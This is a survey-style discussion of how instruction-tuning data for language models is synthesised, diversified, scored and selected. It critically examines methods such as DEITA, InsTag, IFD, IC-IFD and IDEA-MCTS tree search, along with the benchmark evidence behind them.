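The correlation of 0.97 probably overstates how well NovelSum works. Yang and colleagues designed it after studying where the other measures failed on the same LLaMA experiments. It is also sensitive to its settings. Doubling the exponent on density lowers the correlation to 0.76. Their published Vendi scores also fall outside the range of 1 to 10,000 that the definition allows for sets of this size, so they must have computed a different version.

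Some of the 53 sets came from different sources, such as Dolly and ShareGPT, which differ in quality as well as variety. Others repeated as few as 100 distinct examples to reach 10,000, and the LLaMA models trained on these scored worst. Sources and duplicates account for most of the spread in scores. Comparing sets drawn from a single pool is fairer, and there the effect of variety was smaller. Choosing 10,000 examples to maximise NovelSum gave LLaMA-3-8B 6.47 on MT-Bench and 78.07 on AlpacaEval, against 6.18 and 75.47 for random examples. DEITA's rule of skipping examples that are too similar did worse than random selection with LLaMA but better with Qwen.

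Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also held the size of the data set constant in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, the conference version of their report. They drew subsets of 20,000 examples from their own synthetic data, mapped the instructions onto a two-dimensional grid and measured coverage by counting the occupied cells. Student models did better as coverage and difficulty increased, and coverage seemed to matter more at this size.

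Counting topics may not be the best way to measure variety. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) applies a Vendi-type score to gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. Two problems on different subjects count as similar if they would change the parameters in similar ways. This score correlated strongly with how well models generalised in reasoning, much more so than earlier measures. The paper also generates new data with kinds of gradients that are rare in the existing set, and reports that the resulting models did well on unfamiliar benchmarks.

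### Adding variety on purpose

The smallest change to the method is to ask for new instructions instead of harder ones, but the arithmetic experiment shows the limits of this change. GPT-4.1 was told to be creative with names and contexts and to make each problem different, and it ran at a high temperature of 1.5. The sets with few seeds still had low diversity because each new problem had the same structure as its seed.

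Rewriting can also start from a persona. The prompt describes a person, such as a nurse planning night shifts, and the model writes an instruction that this person might give. Each new description can bring in a new subject without a new seed. Tripto and colleagues tested a similar idea by assigning each generated comment an aspect of the video, such as its humour or a technical comparison. Combining assigned aspects with several models made the comments considerably more diverse, though still less diverse than human ones. In the main experiment, the aspects came from groups of real comments, and a developer who wants instructions on neglected subjects may have no similar source.

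The benefit of using several models follows from a short calculation. Suppose that two texts by the same model differ by $a$ on average and two texts by different models differ by $b$. If $K$ models contribute equally, the expected difference between two random texts is

$$\frac{a}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) b$$

With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.5$, chosen for illustration, the mean distance over all pairs is 0.30 for one model, 0.40 for two and 0.49 for fifteen. Adding the second model gives half of the possible gain. But Su and colleagues advise against this measure, and a mixture can score well on it while missing whole subjects.

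Magpie, a method from 2024, uses no seed instructions. It gives an instruction-tuned model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a plausible request and then answers it. No handwritten operation shapes the request, but the method can produce only the kinds of request that the model is already likely to generate.

Infinity Instruct Subject, the data set by Du and colleagues, tries to find gaps and fill them:

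1. A model tags about 7 million existing examples.
2. Four rules select about 1.2 million seeds. They favour rare tags, instructions with more than four tags, and examples that a base model predicts badly or learns little from.
3. A model rewrites the seeds with one of four randomly chosen operations, and another check filters the results for quality and similarity to the seed.
4. A strong model compares a trained student's answers with reference answers, lists its weaknesses and writes new questions about them.

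Du and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on this and other data sets. They tested the resulting models on two benchmarks that rely on an LLM judge. One was a newer version of AlpacaEval, which gives lower scores because it compares models with a stronger reference model. The other was Arena-Hard, which uses more complex requests.

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
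| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 |
| Infinity Instruct Subject | 1.46 million | 36.2 | 35.3 |

Size alone did not determine the result, since GenQA is the largest set and has the lowest Arena-Hard score. But the top two scores can't be attributed to variety either, because the data sets also differ in difficulty and in who or what wrote the responses. On the flat grid, the entropy of Infinity Instruct Subject was 5.02, against 4.98 for Magpie and 4.37 for a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, Infinity Instruct Subject effectively fills only about 5 percent more cells than Magpie, a small difference compared with its 20-point lead on Arena-Hard.

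Du and colleagues tested their seed selection separately, with 50,000 examples each time. Selected seeds gave 6.4 on AlpacaEval and 3.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 4.5 and 3.5 for random examples from the original pool. Choosing rare and difficult seeds therefore helped a little before any rewriting. Most of the final score must come from the later steps, the stronger models that carried them out, or the larger amount of data, but the published comparisons do not separate these causes.

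## How can the quality of an instruction be measured before training?

The surest way to learn whether an instruction is useful for training is to train on it, but testing 250,000 instructions separately is impractical. Developers instead use ratings by a language model or statistics, such as an instruction's length or how well a model predicts its text, though few of these measures test whether the instruction makes sense.

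### Direct ratings

The simplest method is to ask an LLM to score the instruction. Liu and colleagues tried this as a baseline, asking ChatGPT to rate the "difficulty and complexity" of a question from 1 to 10 without giving reasons.

The ratings clustered near the top of the scale. In one example, the seed instruction is to rate a restaurant called Pizzeria Garden "based on your experience". Three successive rewrites make the request more elaborate without changing it much, and the text grows from 11 words to more than 90. ChatGPT gave the seed a 4 and all three rewrites an 8. It also gave an 8 to "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals", which left little room on the scale for harder instructions. None of the restaurant ratings reflects the instruction's main problem, which is that a language model has no experience of the restaurant.

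### DEITA's trained scorers

Liu and colleagues got finer distinctions by having ChatGPT score several versions of the same text side by side. They built DEITA's complexity scorer in three steps:

1. They took 2,000 random Alpaca examples and rewrote each instruction five times with WizardLM's deepening prompts, which gave six versions of each.
2. ChatGPT ranked and scored the six versions together in one prompt.
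3. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to predict the score from the instruction alone.

For the quality scorer, they kept the instruction fixed and had ChatGPT improve the response five times, for example by adding depth and detail. ChatGPT again scored the six versions together, and a second LLaMA learned to predict the score from the instruction and response. DEITA then ranks examples by

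$$s = q \times c$$

where $q$ is the predicted quality and $c$ the predicted complexity. In a conversation, the scores of the separate turns are summed, so a long chat about easy matters can outrank a single hard question.

With this method, the four restaurant instructions scored 2, 3, 4 and 5. These scores are more spread out but not clearly more accurate, because the last version adds almost no requirements to those in the second. A scorer trained on such data may partly learn to recognise the wordy style of rewritten text. The procedure as described also has no step to remove failed rewrites, so an instruction that had lost its input could still serve as an example of high complexity.

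The quality scores have a similar problem. One instruction asks for the title of a book about a political movement. The first response, which gives a title in one sentence, scored 2. The last response scored 5, although it omits the first half of that title and takes more than 100 words, most of them general praise.

Even so, side-by-side scoring was better for choosing training data. In selections from the same 50,000 examples, the complexity scorer beat direct ratings by 0.57 points on MT-Bench in the stronger pool and 0.42 in the weaker one.

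### Counting intentions with InsTag

*#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rating with a count of the intentions in an instruction. ChatGPT lists these as short tags and explains each one. For "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy", the tags are "food recommendation", "quantity" and "health", so the instruction has a complexity of three.

ChatGPT generated the tags without a fixed list, producing more than 100,000 different ones across 17 data sets. Lu and colleagues dropped tags that occurred fewer than 20 times, leaving 8,541, then merged variants in spelling and meaning, leaving 6,587. They also merged tags that nearly always appeared together, such as "loop" and "for loop", because these would otherwise count twice.

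GPT-4 judged all the tags correct in 96.1 percent of 2,000 sampled instructions. To check that GPT-4 was not approving everything, the researchers replaced some tags with similar but wrong ones, and it accepted only 6.1 percent of those cases. However, this test does not detect missing tags. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may overlook some intentions, which lowers the tag count.

The tag count was tested on ten sets of 6,000 examples, drawn from a pool of about 306,000, with averages from 6.7 to 16.6 tags. MT-Bench scores tended to rise with the number of tags, though small differences in the count had no clear effect. All ten sets also beat random samples, which averaged about 4.5 tags. However, the ten sets covered every tag in the pool and the random samples covered only 72 percent, so broader coverage may explain part of the advantage. Because tags are counted over a whole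 conversation, a high count may also come from many simple requests in a row.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, training on the examples with the most tags gave an MT-Bench score of 6.18 in the stronger pool, compared with 5.84 for randomly selected examples. In the weaker pool, the two scores were almost equal, at 4.98 and 4.93.

A tag count does not measure whether the intentions are compatible. The requirement that Nedy eat crackers blindfolded on one foot would probably add a tag or two without affecting the arithmetic.

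### Instruction-following difficulty (IFD)

IFD needs no judge. It compares how hard a response is to predict with and without the instruction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, defined it as a ratio of two average losses:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction and $y$ is the response. $L(y \mid x)$ is the usual training loss, averaged over the response tokens, and $L(y)$ is the same loss computed without the instruction. The table uses the instruction "Name the three Baltic states" as an example. The losses are invented, and each word counts as one token.

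| Response token | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| , | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Latvia | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| and | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lithuania | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 2.30 | 0.38 |

The IFD is 0.38 / 2.30, or about 0.17. The instruction makes the response very easy to predict, so the model has little left to learn from the pair. If the response were a short story, the instruction might lower the average loss only from 3.0 to 2.7, for an IFD of 0.90. Li, Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs with the highest IFD below 1 and discard those above 1. In the discarded pairs, the instruction makes the response harder to predict and probably does not match it.

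Later papers often use a ratio of perplexities instead, which equals $\exp(L(y \mid x) - L(y))$. The two versions can rank examples differently, so an "IFD score" is ambiguous unless the paper gives its formula. If the instruction lowers one response's loss from 4.0 to 3.2 and another's from 1.0 to 0.7, the first has the higher ratio of losses (0.80 against 0.70) but the lower ratio of perplexities (0.45 against 0.74).

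In the Alpaca data, the top 5 percent by IFD contained many requests to write a story or explain a concept, while the bottom 5 percent contained many requests to edit or rewrite a sentence. Li, Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that IFD finds instructions that need creativity and deep understanding. A simpler explanation is that an edited sentence is easier to predict from its instruction than a story is, because the instruction already contains most of the sentence. IFD may also give some failed rewrites higher scores. If an instruction omits the animals to be classified and the response model makes some up, the instruction gives little help in predicting them, which raises the score.

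A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on the top 5 percent of Alpaca by IFD score did better than one trained on all of it. Human raters preferred the model trained on the smaller set in 49 of 100 comparisons and the other model in 26. With the top 10 percent of WizardLM's data, the result was much closer, at 37 to 31. Both selections lowered the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, by about five points. Liu and colleagues found that IFD barely beat random selection in their stronger pool (5.91 against 5.84 on MT-Bench) and did much worse than random selection in the weaker one (2.46 against 4.93).

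IFD takes little compute because a small model can calculate it. The follow-up paper, *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Its IFD rankings had correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 with those of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The rankings matched much less closely at the top, where the two models' highest-ranked 5 percent of Alpaca had only 28 percent of examples in common, though chance would give 5 percent. Training on the examples selected with GPT-2 still gave better results than training on the full set, so the exact ranking may not matter much.

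Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, identified two further weaknesses of IFD. First, many response tokens hardly depend on the instruction. In one version of Alpaca, the instruction changed GPT-2's log-probability by no more than 0.01 for about 22 percent of response tokens. A response made up entirely of such tokens would have an IFD of about 0.99, nearly the highest score allowed, even though it would hardly depend on the instruction. Second, the score can change sharply with the wording. Replacing "average" with "mean" in a request for the average of four integers made the score drop steeply.

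T-SHIRT scores only the tokens that the instruction affects most. It also makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, and prefers examples whose scores stay high and stable. Models trained on the 5 percent of the data that T-SHIRT selected scored up to 5.48 points higher, on average across eight benchmarks, than models trained on all the data.

### IC-IFD and the difficulty penalty

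Hui and colleagues found that IFD tends to rise when instructions become excessively difficult, even if the student gets worse. They proposed a variant, Instruction Complex-Aware IFD or IC-IFD, which also divides by the average loss on the instruction itself:

$$\text{IC-IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(x)\, L(y)} = \frac{\mathrm{IFD}(x, y)}{L(x)}$$

In another invented example, the request for a short story has an IFD of 0.90 and an average instruction loss of 3.0, while a tangled rewrite has an IFD of 0.95 and an instruction loss of 5.0. IFD ranks the rewrite higher, but IC-IFD ranks it lower, at 0.19 against 0.30. IC-IFD penalizes text that is hard to predict, even if the task itself is easy. A simple question full of unusual names may have a higher loss than a deep mathematical question in plain words.

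The main test used the third round of Alpaca rewrites by the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the round after which the student's IFEval score fell. Hui and colleagues used each of four measures to select a quarter of the data, then trained Llama 3 8B on each selection. The length and perplexity filters removed the longest and the least predictable instructions, respectively.

| Data kept | IFEval score |
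|---|---|
| All of the third round | 33.1 |
| 25 percent, by instruction length | 29.9 |
| 25 percent, by instruction perplexity | 27.9 |
| 25 percent, by IFD | 30.9 |
| 25 percent, by IC-IFD | 34.0 |

Selecting data by IC-IFD raised the score by 0.9 points over the full set, while selecting by each of the other measures lowered it. That gain is about five of IFEval's roughly 500 prompts, and it is smaller than the standard error, which is about two points for a score near 34 percent. The comparison also didn't include a random quarter of the data, so it does not show how much using less data lowers the score by itself. Training on the whole second round gave 36.8, so the IC-IFD filter recovered only about a quarter of what the third round had lost.

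In a second test, on the original Alpaca data, student models trained on data selected by IC-IFD beat those trained on data selected by IFD, with GPT-4 as the judge. This held for two base models and for selections of 5, 10 and 15 percent of the data.

### Four simple metrics on equal token budgets

Necula and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of simple metrics. They tested four, with about the same number of training tokens for every option. In the formulas, $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and the response.

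| Metric | Formula | High for |
|---|---|---|
| Length | $n_x + n_y$ | Long examples |
| Response ratio | $n_y / n_x$ | Long answers to short prompts |
| Semantic density | Average of $1/(1 + \log(f+1))$ over response tokens, where $f$ is the token's frequency in the responses | Answers with rare words |
| Alignment | Cosine similarity of the prompt's and the response's embeddings | Answers close in meaning to the prompt |

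For each metric, the researchers divided the examples by score into low, middle and high bins, each with about a third of the tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. The 48 runs covered two base models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), two data sets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), four metrics and three bins. Both data sets are large collections of language tasks, many with very short answers.

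Each model was tested 12 times during training. Each test measured the model's perplexity on held-out examples, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated its answers to 100 held-out prompts from 1 to 10. If a metric is useful, the model trained on its high bin should have the lowest perplexity and the best ratings.

Response ratio separated the bins most consistently. Its high bin beat its other two bins on perplexity by a wider margin than the other metrics' high bins did, and its ratings were at the upper end in all four pairings of model and data set. The ratings are weaker evidence because their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. Length did not separate the bins reliably. Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN its middle bin had a lower perplexity than its high bin.

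Necula and colleagues suspected that alignment was partly a proxy for response ratio. In Natural Instructions, 48.7 percent of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the high alignment bin. In FLAN, 49.2 percent were in the middle bin, which had performed unexpectedly well.

They checked this by cross-ablation. They removed the high response-ratio bin, divided the remaining data into new bins by alignment and trained again, then repeated the process with the two metrics swapped, for another 24 runs in total. With Qwen on FLAN, removing the high-ratio examples ended the middle alignment bin's advantage, while removing the high-alignment examples hardly changed the results for response ratio. Response ratio therefore seems to be the more fundamental metric.

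This is probably because the student learns mainly from response tokens. On FLAN, the median example in the high-ratio bin had a 44-token prompt and a 24.5-token answer, compared with a 113.5-token prompt and a 3-token answer in the other two bins. Judging by these medians, answers made up about 36 percent of the tokens in the high bin and 3 percent in the others. The bins had equal numbers of tokens, so the high bin had many times more response tokens. The result may therefore reflect the number of response tokens in the examples as much as their quality.

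The study used a single random seed, 10 percent samples of the training data and models of similar size. Neither data set was made by rewriting. Evol-Instruct data has few one-word answers, so response ratio may distinguish less well between its examples. A constraint that lengthens the prompt but not the answer would also lower the ratio, whether or not the constraint was useful.

### Instruction, response or pair?

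A high score has a different meaning depending on which part of the example the measure judges.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct difficulty rating | Instruction | Rating from 1 to 10 | Instruction |
| DEITA complexity | Instruction | Predicted score | Instruction |
| InsTag | Instruction | Number of intentions | Instruction |
| AlpaGasus rating | Instruction and response | Accuracy from 0 to 5 | Response |
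| DEITA quality | Instruction and response | Predicted score | Response |
| Semantic density | Response | Average rarity of tokens | Response |
| IFD | Instruction and response | Ratio, usually below 1 | Pair |
| IC-IFD | Instruction and response | IFD divided by instruction loss | Pair |
| Response ratio | Instruction and response | Ratio of lengths | Pair |
| Alignment | Instruction and response | Similarity in meaning | Pair |

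The three measures applied to the instruction itself all assess how demanding it is. None of them assesses whether the instruction is clear or has an answer, the properties that unguided rewriting tends to damage. A rating of the response can reveal a faulty instruction, but only if the judge notices that the response relies on a guess.

A clear instruction can also have little training value. "Name the three Baltic states" is unambiguous, but a model that already answers it correctly learns almost nothing from it. With the usual loss, training pushes the model towards a correct token with strength $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. In the invented example, the loss of 0.1 on "Lithuania" means a probability of about 0.90, so the push is only 0.10. For "Estonia" the push is 0.63, so training on this pair would mostly make the model more likely to start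 its answer with Estonia. A clear instruction also adds little if the set already contains many close variants of it.

### Biased judges and scores as targets

The restaurant and book examples suggest that ChatGPT gives higher scores to longer text even when the extra words add nothing. Necula and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling their judge not to reward length, creativity or polish that the task did not require, but they did not test whether this worked.

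LLM judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A model won only if it was ahead in both, or ahead in one and tied in the other. A judge that ranks six versions of an instruction in one prompt may have the same bias, but showing it every possible order would take 720 prompts per instruction.

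Ratings also vary when a judge repeats them. GPT-4 rated the same InsTag-trained model three times on MT-Bench and gave it 6.49, 6.46 and 6.38. That range of 0.11 is larger than the model's average lead of 0.09 over WizardLM.

Averaging a judge's repeated ratings reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent preference. *TACOS* (2025) warns that selecting data by a model's ratings risks overfitting to that model's biases, and proposes scoring examples by comparison. DS², a baseline in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, estimates how often a judge mistakes each score for another and corrects the ratings accordingly. If the judge often gives a 5 to examples that deserve a 3, the method can lower confidence in its 5s. One table of error rates for all examples would not capture a bias that affects only long ones.

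These biases matter more when the score becomes a target, because a rewriting method can add whatever raises it, such as extra words or unrelated requirements, while a selection method can only choose from existing texts. Hui and colleagues' third round with the 8B model, for example, had the highest difficulty rating but lowered the student's IFEval score. The same risk arises when a tree search uses trained scorers as its reward.

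### Training a small model on a sample

The most direct test before full training is to train a small model on a sample of the data and measure what it learns. It covers the instructions, the responses and the mix of examples together, and does not depend on a theory of what makes an instruction good.

*Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a 27-billion-parameter model for semiconductor engineering, describes small training experiments as a second stage of quality control. The developers first check individual synthetic examples for completeness, solvability and correct answers. They then run the experiments under constant settings and compare the results by subject and difficulty. When the trained model does badly in a subject, they look for missing topics, the wrong difficulty or faulty questions, and adjust the next batch of data. The report does not give the cost of these experiments or compare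 the final model with one built without them.

Running the test takes much longer than computing a score. Necula and colleagues needed about 1,920 hours on a small set of GPUs, or roughly 27 hours for each of their 72 runs. Fu and colleagues scored 52,000 examples with GPT-2 in about 40 minutes on one GPU. A smaller student and a smaller sample would shorten training but make the results noisier. If two students score about 35 percent on separate sets of prompts, each set needs around 4,500 prompts for a two-point gap to equal two standard errors. Giving both students the same prompts reduces that number, but the random seed adds variation that more prompts cannot remove.

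A training run also evaluates a whole set of examples, so it cannot identify the faulty ones. A developer can use training runs to compare two rewriting prompts, or the second round of rewriting with the third, but needs another check to decide which instructions to drop.

The data that works best for a small student may also differ from the data that works best for a large one. Among Hui and colleagues' seven Qwen 2.5 students, only the two smallest scored higher on IFEval with the 70B model's rewrites than with the 8B model's. Their gaps of 1.1 and 0.4 points are within the noise, but a developer who used either small student to choose the data would have chosen the worse data for all five larger models.

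## Can a tree search steer the rewriting?

A program can use scores to guide rewriting as well as to rank finished instructions. If it scores every rewrite, it can decide which version to rewrite next and when to stop. Li and colleagues built such a program, IDEA-MCTS, to replace the random choices of Evol-Instruct. MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from programs that play Go. A Go program tries out sequences of moves, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and spends most of its time on the moves that have done best so far. Researchers have since combined the algorithm with language models for other tasks, and the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) cites examples from writing hardware code to making recommendations in conversation.

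### How IDEA-MCTS works

The seed instruction is the root of the tree. Applying a rewriting operation to an instruction produces a child instruction. WizardLM had six operations, and IDEA-MCTS has twelve. Nine of them add something: goals, constraints, task requirements, problem-solving skills, reasoning, specialist knowledge, everyday topics, real-world applications or emotion. Two set the role of the person asking or the format of the answer, and one creates a new instruction in the same domain.

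Each new instruction $z$ gets a reward

$$v(z) = q(z) + d(z) + c(z)$$

where $q$ is its quality, $c$ its complexity and $d$ the number of intentions it contains, which the paper calls diversity. The scorers are those of DEITA and InsTag, which Li and colleagues trained further on 1,000 examples. The search then makes several passes through the tree, each with five stages:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and moves down the tree, each time to the child with the highest UCT value (explained below).
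2. **Expansion.** When it reaches an instruction without children, it picks five operations, and the rewriting model writes a child for each.
3. **Evaluation.** The scorers compute the reward of the new instructions.
4. **Simulation.** Selection and expansion continue until an instruction is more than four rewrites deep or has a reward above 10.
5. **Backpropagation.** The program uses the reward at that end point to update the value of every instruction on the path.

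UCT is short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". For a child $z$ of a parent $p$,

$$\mathrm{UCT}(z) = V(z) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(z)}}$$

where $N$ counts visits and $V(z)$ is the child's value so far. The square root is a bonus for children that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$, which Li and colleagues set to 1, controls its size.

Suppose that the search has visited a parent five times. Child A has a value of 9.0 after three visits, and child B has a value of 8.5 after one. Their UCT values are

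$$9.0 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 5}{3}} \approx 9.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8.5 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 5}{1}} \approx 9.77$$

so the search picks B, although A has done better so far. If the new pass through B ends with a reward $v$, the value of B becomes

$$V(z) = V_{\text{old}}(z)\,\frac{N(z)-1}{N(z)} + \frac{v}{N(z)}$$

which is a running average. With a reward of 8.0, B's value falls to 8.25. Its UCT value is now 9.20 and A's is 9.77, so the next pass returns to A.

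In a tree search, an instruction's value depends on how good its later rewrites are, as well as on its own score. The search can therefore keep a plain version that leads to a very good one two rounds later, which a filter that scores each rewrite separately would drop.

In practice, the search can make little use of this advantage. Li and colleagues made only three passes per seed. The usual form of UCT is also designed for rewards between 0 and 1, whereas these rewards are mostly between 6 and 12, so an exploration bonus of about one point affects the choice only when two children have similar values. The procedure may differ little from generating five rewrites at each step and continuing with the best.

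### What the students gained

Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 1,000 random Alpaca seeds and answer the rewritten instructions. They then drew 1,000 examples at random from the paths between the roots and the end points, and trained four student models on them. If every seed supplied equally many candidates, about a third of the seeds would have no example in the training set. The reward doesn't prevent this, because it measures each instruction separately, not how well the whole set covers different subjects.

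The table compares random rewriting and tree search, each with WizardLM's shorter list of operations and with the expanded list. The data score is the average of quality, complexity and number of intentions. The other columns give win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Data score | LLaMA2 | LLaMA3 | Phi-3 | Mistral | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2.19 | 45.59 | 56.27 | 55.22 | 57.52 | 53.65 |
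| Random, short list | 2.87 | 46.46 | 57.08 | 56.09 | 57.52 | 54.29 |
| Search, short list | 3.53 | 47.89 | 57.52 | 57.64 | 57.57 | 55.16 |
| Random, expanded list | 3.17 | 49.32 | 58.12 | 59.44 | 60.11 | 56.75 |
| Search, expanded list | 3.81 | 51.61 | 60.37 | 62.36 | 62.80 | 59.29 |

The full method beat random rewriting with all four student models, by 3.3 to 6.3 points and by 5.0 on average. A win rate near 60 percent on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a single gain of this size could be partly luck. Four gains in the same direction are more convincing. Three annotators who compared answers without knowing their source also preferred the model trained on data from the search.

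The gain was much smaller on tests that don't use a judge. On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, LLaMA2 averaged 52.30 with the full method and 51.95 with random rewriting. On GSM8K, one of the five, the scores were 13.72 and 13.50, a difference of three problems out of 1,319. The paper does not correct its AlpacaEval scores for length, so part of the five-point gain may come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

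### Is random choice the main fault?

Li and colleagues blamed both the short list of operations and the random choice among them, and tested them separately. On Mistral, replacing random choice with search raised the win rate from 57.52% to 57.57%, a difference of less than one prompt out of 805. Expanding the list while still choosing at random raised it to 60.11%, and doing both raised it to 62.80%.

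The other students show a similar pattern. On average, search alone added 0.9 points and the expanded list alone added 2.5. Search helped more when it had the expanded list to choose from, adding another 2.5 points. Averaged over the two orders in which the changes can be made, the expanded list accounts for about 3.3 points of the five-point gain and search for about 1.7.

These results suggest that choosing operations at random was a smaller problem than the list of operations itself. If every operation on the list only makes a request to name three countries wordier, choosing carefully among them cannot help much. But when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaMA2 with seeds from Dolly, search alone helped slightly more than the expanded list alone. Search raised the win rate from 48.07 to 50.00, the expanded list raised it to 49.50, and the two together raised it to 51.18. All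 these gaps are small enough to be partly noise.

A similar result comes from research on programs instead of instructions. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system in which language models improve programs step by step, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem. Sampling programs independently and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Sampling in several rounds, with some earlier programs in the prompt, did so on six.

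The search space mattered more than the choice of search method. On one problem, where lower is better, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. Similarly, a longer list of operations lets a search reach more instructions.

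### The scorers as guide and judge

The rise in the data score from 2.19 to 3.81 is weak evidence that the instructions improved, because the search optimised for the same kinds of score, including their biases.

Even an unbiased scorer would overstate the improvement. Suppose that the true usefulness of five rewrites varies with standard deviation $\tau$ and that the scorer adds an independent error with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. If both are normally distributed, picking the rewrite with the highest score gives these expected gains over a random pick:

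$$\text{gain in score} \approx 1.16\sqrt{\tau^2+\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{gain in usefulness} \approx 1.16\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\varepsilon^2}}$$

When the error in the scores varies as much as usefulness does, only half of the gain in score is a gain in usefulness. Selection still improves the average step in the random walk described earlier, but by less than the gain in score.

The students' results support this concern. Search with the short list produced data that scored 3.53, well above the 3.17 for data produced by random choice from the expanded list. Yet all four students did better on AlpacaEval when trained on the lower-scoring data.

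The breakdown of the score helps explain the mismatch. With the short list, search raised the sum of the three scores by 1.95 points over random rewriting, but only 0.14 of that came from quality. The rest came from more intentions and greater complexity. Because the reward is a plain sum, an instruction can lose a point of quality and still score higher overall by gaining two intentions.

None of the three scores measures whether an instruction has an answer. The complexity prompt allows ChatGPT to give the top mark of 6 to a question that is "too complex for you to answer it". A scorer trained on such ratings may reward impossible questions, and the search would then favor them. An impossible question could also satisfy the stopping rule. With a complexity of 6, a quality of 3 and two intentions, it would have a reward of 11 and count as a success.

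### Operations derived from the test

Some of the new operations came from AlpacaEval itself. Li and colleagues had a language model list the key features of instructions from the benchmark, then turn those features into rewriting operations. They note that operations made this way contain the words "such as". In the published list, five operations have those words in their descriptions: specialist knowledge, real-world applications, emotional expression, input style and output format.

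Using a test to design training data is legitimate if the aim is to do well on that kind of task, and RDS+ does something similar with sample questions. But AlpacaEval is then a poor test of whether the expanded list is better in general, because the gain may partly reflect a closer match between the training instructions and the test prompts.

MT-Bench is a fairer check because Li and colleagues did not use it to design operations. The full method scored 6.94 on it, against 6.54 for ordinary random rewriting. The paper gives an average of 6.69 for random rewriting with the expanded list, but the scores for the two turns, 6.56 and 7.14, average 6.85. If the turn scores are right, adding search to the expanded list raised the score by only 0.09 points. GPT-4's repeated ratings of one InsTag-trained model varied by slightly more than that.

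### A question about the Baltic states

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with the seed "Name the three Baltic states". In the final version, the user asks the model to name the states and "express excitement while sharing them", and adds that it can also describe where they are on a map.

Unlike the earlier failed rewrites, this one is clear, complete and easy to answer, but it is hardly a better instruction than the original. The location adds a little geography. The excitement adds an intention, which probably raises the reward, but it doesn't require any more knowledge or reasoning. A student model trained on the result practises writing about Estonia in an enthusiastic tone. This is an odd example to showcase a method meant to prevent pointless additions.

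The paper's other examples are mixed. "Name five famous French writers" becomes a request for writers from the 19th and 20th centuries, with a short biography, a notable work and the influence of each. This requires much more knowledge and still has good answers. A request for a conversation about a dream gains little more than the adjectives "detailed", "vivid" and "exciting". A question about controlling one's finances becomes a request to "identify and implement" the best methods, although a model that only writes text cannot implement them.

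### What the search costs

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the search's calls to the rewriting model cost money, but they do not report how much or compare the cost with the gains. Their settings imply a rough upper limit of 75 rewrites per seed, since each of the three passes can go five levels deep with five rewrites at each level. Many passes stop earlier because the reward exceeds 10, and later passes reuse parts of the tree. For 1,000 seeds, the limit is 75,000 rewrites to obtain 1,000 training examples. By comparison, WizardLM made 208,000 rewrites and ended with about 250,000 examples, including seeds.

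The experiment matches the number of training examples but not the number of rewrites. A fairer baseline would generate the same number of rewrites at random with the same operations, score them with the same scorers and train on the best. Li and colleagues did not test this, so the gain they attribute to tree search could come from generating many candidates and discarding most of them.

### Tree-of-Evolution

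*Tree-of-Evolution* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied a simpler search to programming exercises. It started from 5,000 random snippets of code from GitHub rather than from instructions. GPT-4o wrote up to three exercises inspired by each snippet, then up to three new exercises from each of those, for three rounds in all.

An exercise's score is the sum of its challenge and its diversity. GPT-4o rates challenge from 1 to 10. Diversity is ten times the embedding distance to the nearest of the other trees' most challenging exercises, one from each tree. Unlike the "diversity" in IDEA-MCTS, this measure compares an exercise with the rest of the data, so a near-copy of an exercise from another tree scores low.

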